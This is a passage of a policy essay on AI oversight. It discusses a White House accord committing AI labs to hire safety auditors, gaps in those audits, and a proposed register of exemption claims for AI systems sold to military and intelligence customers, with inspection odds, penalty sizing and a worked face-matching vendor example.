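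The companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

It is unclear whether the audits will cover government-only products. The White House said in a statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A government model that breaks into other computers is at least as worrying as a public one, so a serious audit ought to cover both. But none of these accounts mentions a term on government-only products, and each company will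 probably decide with its auditor whether to include them.

An auditor who gets access will still see only part of how the product is made and used. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the requests that officials send to Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. An auditor hired by Anthropic could test the model before delivery and examine the company's own controls, but would need the government's permission and a clearance to learn how anyone uses it. Without both, the audit would leave out how the model is used, which is the most important evidence for an exemption based on purpose.

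The auditor's independence is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but her objection is sound. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or could have helped to design the controls under review. Readers could also assume that a favourable report on a developer's public chatbot covers its military version, unless the report lists what the auditor left out.

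The accord's supervisors include some of the industry's most important customers. According to Stan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who defended its break with Anthropic. They have good reason to want reliable models, but less reason to want an outsider checking whether their own agencies' suppliers are exempt from civilian law. The accord also binds only its six signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed contracts with the Pentagon in May, are not among them, and neither are Palantir and Clearview.

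According to a line that Rugaber and colleagues quote from the accord, it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Such a law could require auditors to list every exemption a company claims and every product they did not examine, which would take them little extra work.

### A register of exemption claims

A better register would begin with the supplier. Before a company first delivered a system that it considered exempt because of the customer or the purpose, it would file a sealed declaration with an independent reviewer whose staff had security clearance. It would not have to wait for approval. The declaration would contain:

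- the company's name and that of the director who signs for it;
- the product, its version and a digital fingerprint of the delivered files;
- the legal provision that the company relies on;
- the customer and its class: armed forces, intelligence, police, other public body or private;
- the intended use, in a statement that the customer signs;
- whether the company delivers the system or runs it for the customer;
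- other customers for the same product or a close relative of it;
- the place where the company keeps its contracts, training records and test results.

A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Identical files give identical strings, so an inspector can show, without reading the code, that a police force has the same software as an army. But changing a single number in a model changes the whole string, so two fingerprints may differ only because the vendor retrained the model. The inspector would then need the training records to check whether one version came from the other.

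The same register could hold the written releases proposed in the sample clause, if a legislature adopted them. Because the register records the company's own claim, it would also work with the AI Act's current exclusion, which requires no release.

Once a year the reviewer would publish how many declarations were in force, by legal provision and class of customer, and how many the office had inspected and how many it had rejected. Small counts could reveal secret contracts. If a country has one foreign intelligence service and its count rises from three to four just after a trade fair, a competitor may guess who won the contract. The reviewer could avoid this by merging small classes or writing "fewer than ten". The public could then count the declarations even when it couldn't read them, as it can with Britain's certificates.

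The company would have to file again before it delivered to a new class of customer, and whenever it learned that an existing customer had changed how it used the system. The AI Act already contains a similar idea in Recital 131, under which providers of high-risk systems should register substantial modifications. A new class of customer is easier to recognise than a substantial modification, because a company would know, for example, when it first sold to the police.

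Cleared inspectors could not examine every declaration, so they would choose some at random and others in response to complaints. If they chose one in five at random each year, a false declaration would have a 20 per cent chance of inspection in any one year and about a 67 per cent chance over five years, since the chance of escaping inspection in all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

The chance of being caught determines how large the penalty must be to deter a false claim. Suppose a company lies to save €400,000, the highest compliance cost that Yew and colleagues cite. If it has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed €2 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If inspectors miss half of the false declarations they examine, that chance halves and the penalty must exceed €4 million.

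The AI Act's existing fines would deter some companies but not others. The maximum fine for giving misleading answers to an authority's request is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €100,000, a quarter of what it might save. The register would therefore need its own penalty, with a minimum linked to the cost the company avoided.

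No realistic fine would deter some companies from making a false claim, because the law bans their product for civilian buyers and their whole business depends on the exemption. The law should therefore also remove the exemption from any product that a company has knowingly misdescribed, from the date of the false declaration, and bar the company from claiming another for several years. A company that corrects an honest mistake within, say, 60 days should not be fined, because a fine would give it a reason to hide the mistake.

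### The example vendor

At stage 1, the vendor files a declaration that names the defence ministry and says soldiers will use the face-matching system to check visitors at military bases. The ministry signs its part, and the public count rises by one. If inspectors pick this declaration, they read the contract and sales documents at the vendor's office and the search logs at the ministry. The logs may also show a civilian use, such as recording when office staff arrive. The ministry rather than the vendor would be responsible for that use.

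The vendor must file again when it sells to the police at stage 2. That sale ends its exclusion from the AI Act, so the reviewer tells the authority that supervises police AI to expect an entry in the secure section of the EU database. The sale to the private security firm at stage 3 adds an entry in the public section, where a journalist can find it.

Suppose the vendor hides both later sales and leaves its first declaration unchanged. A random inspection might find the payments in its accounts. The sales might also come to light if the security firm has put up notices in shopping centres naming its supplier, or if a wrongly accused shopper asks the firm where the match came from. An inspector could then check the firm's copy of the product against the fingerprint in the ministry's declaration. If they matched, this would prove that a supposedly military product was in civilian use.

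### Weak points of the register

The buyer might capture the reviewer. People with high security clearance have often worked for the services they would inspect, and may hope to do so again. A defence ministry that also funded the reviewer could put pressure on it without giving an order. Parliament should therefore appoint the reviewer for a single fixed term and set its budget. Publishing the number of rejections would also help, because ten years without one would look suspicious. A ministry could still keep a second set of logs, and the MI5 case shows that an inspector can miss a serious problem for years when the agency does not report it. Concealment would be riskier if the official who signs the customer's statement were personally liable for a false one.

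The supplier is unlikely to report that its customer has changed how it uses the system, because a company with a single government buyer would risk its whole income by doing so. The law could let employees of either party report to the reviewer in confidence, with the same protection as other whistleblowers.

Leaks are the most serious objection, since a full set of declarations would be as valuable to a foreign spy as the signed releases in the sample clause. The reviewer could reduce the danger by keeping only a reference number, the fingerprint and the names of two contacts. The vendor and the customer would keep the rest on their own premises, much as police forces keep their files under Article 78. Inspectors would then have to travel, and comparing declarations would take longer. Some risk would remain, but it would exist without the register too. In February 2020, for example, Clearview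 told its customers that an intruder had gained access to its client list.

Foreign customers may refuse any inspection. If a vendor sells its system to a US Army base in Germany, for example, it needs the exclusion because the sale takes place in the EU, but the Army is very unlikely to let a German inspector read its logs. The inspector could still examine the evidence the vendor holds, including the contract and the manual. For the rest, the two governments could agree to accept each other's inspections. Article 78 already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement.

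If a customer refuses both an inspection and a signed statement, the law could deny the supplier the exemption without restricting the foreign army's own use. The supplier would then have to comply in full or give up the sale, and a powerful ally might buy elsewhere. Losing the sale would hurt the supplier, but granting the exemption anyway would reward the customers that reveal least, including interior ministries with a record of using surveillance against dissidents. American policy on blocked export checks follows the same logic.

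The cost should be modest compared with defence budgets. No government publishes how many AI products their sellers treat as exempt, but suppose, for illustration, that a country had 500 declarations in force and inspected 100 a year. If each inspection took two inspectors two weeks, that would be 400 weeks of work, or about nine full-time inspectors. Waiting for their security clearances would probably cause more delay than funding their salaries, since Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a clearance. A declaration would mostly repeat facts the vendor already had to know to sign the contract. A legislature could begin with the declarations and the public count, which need few staff, and decide how many inspectors to hire once it knew how many products were declared exempt.
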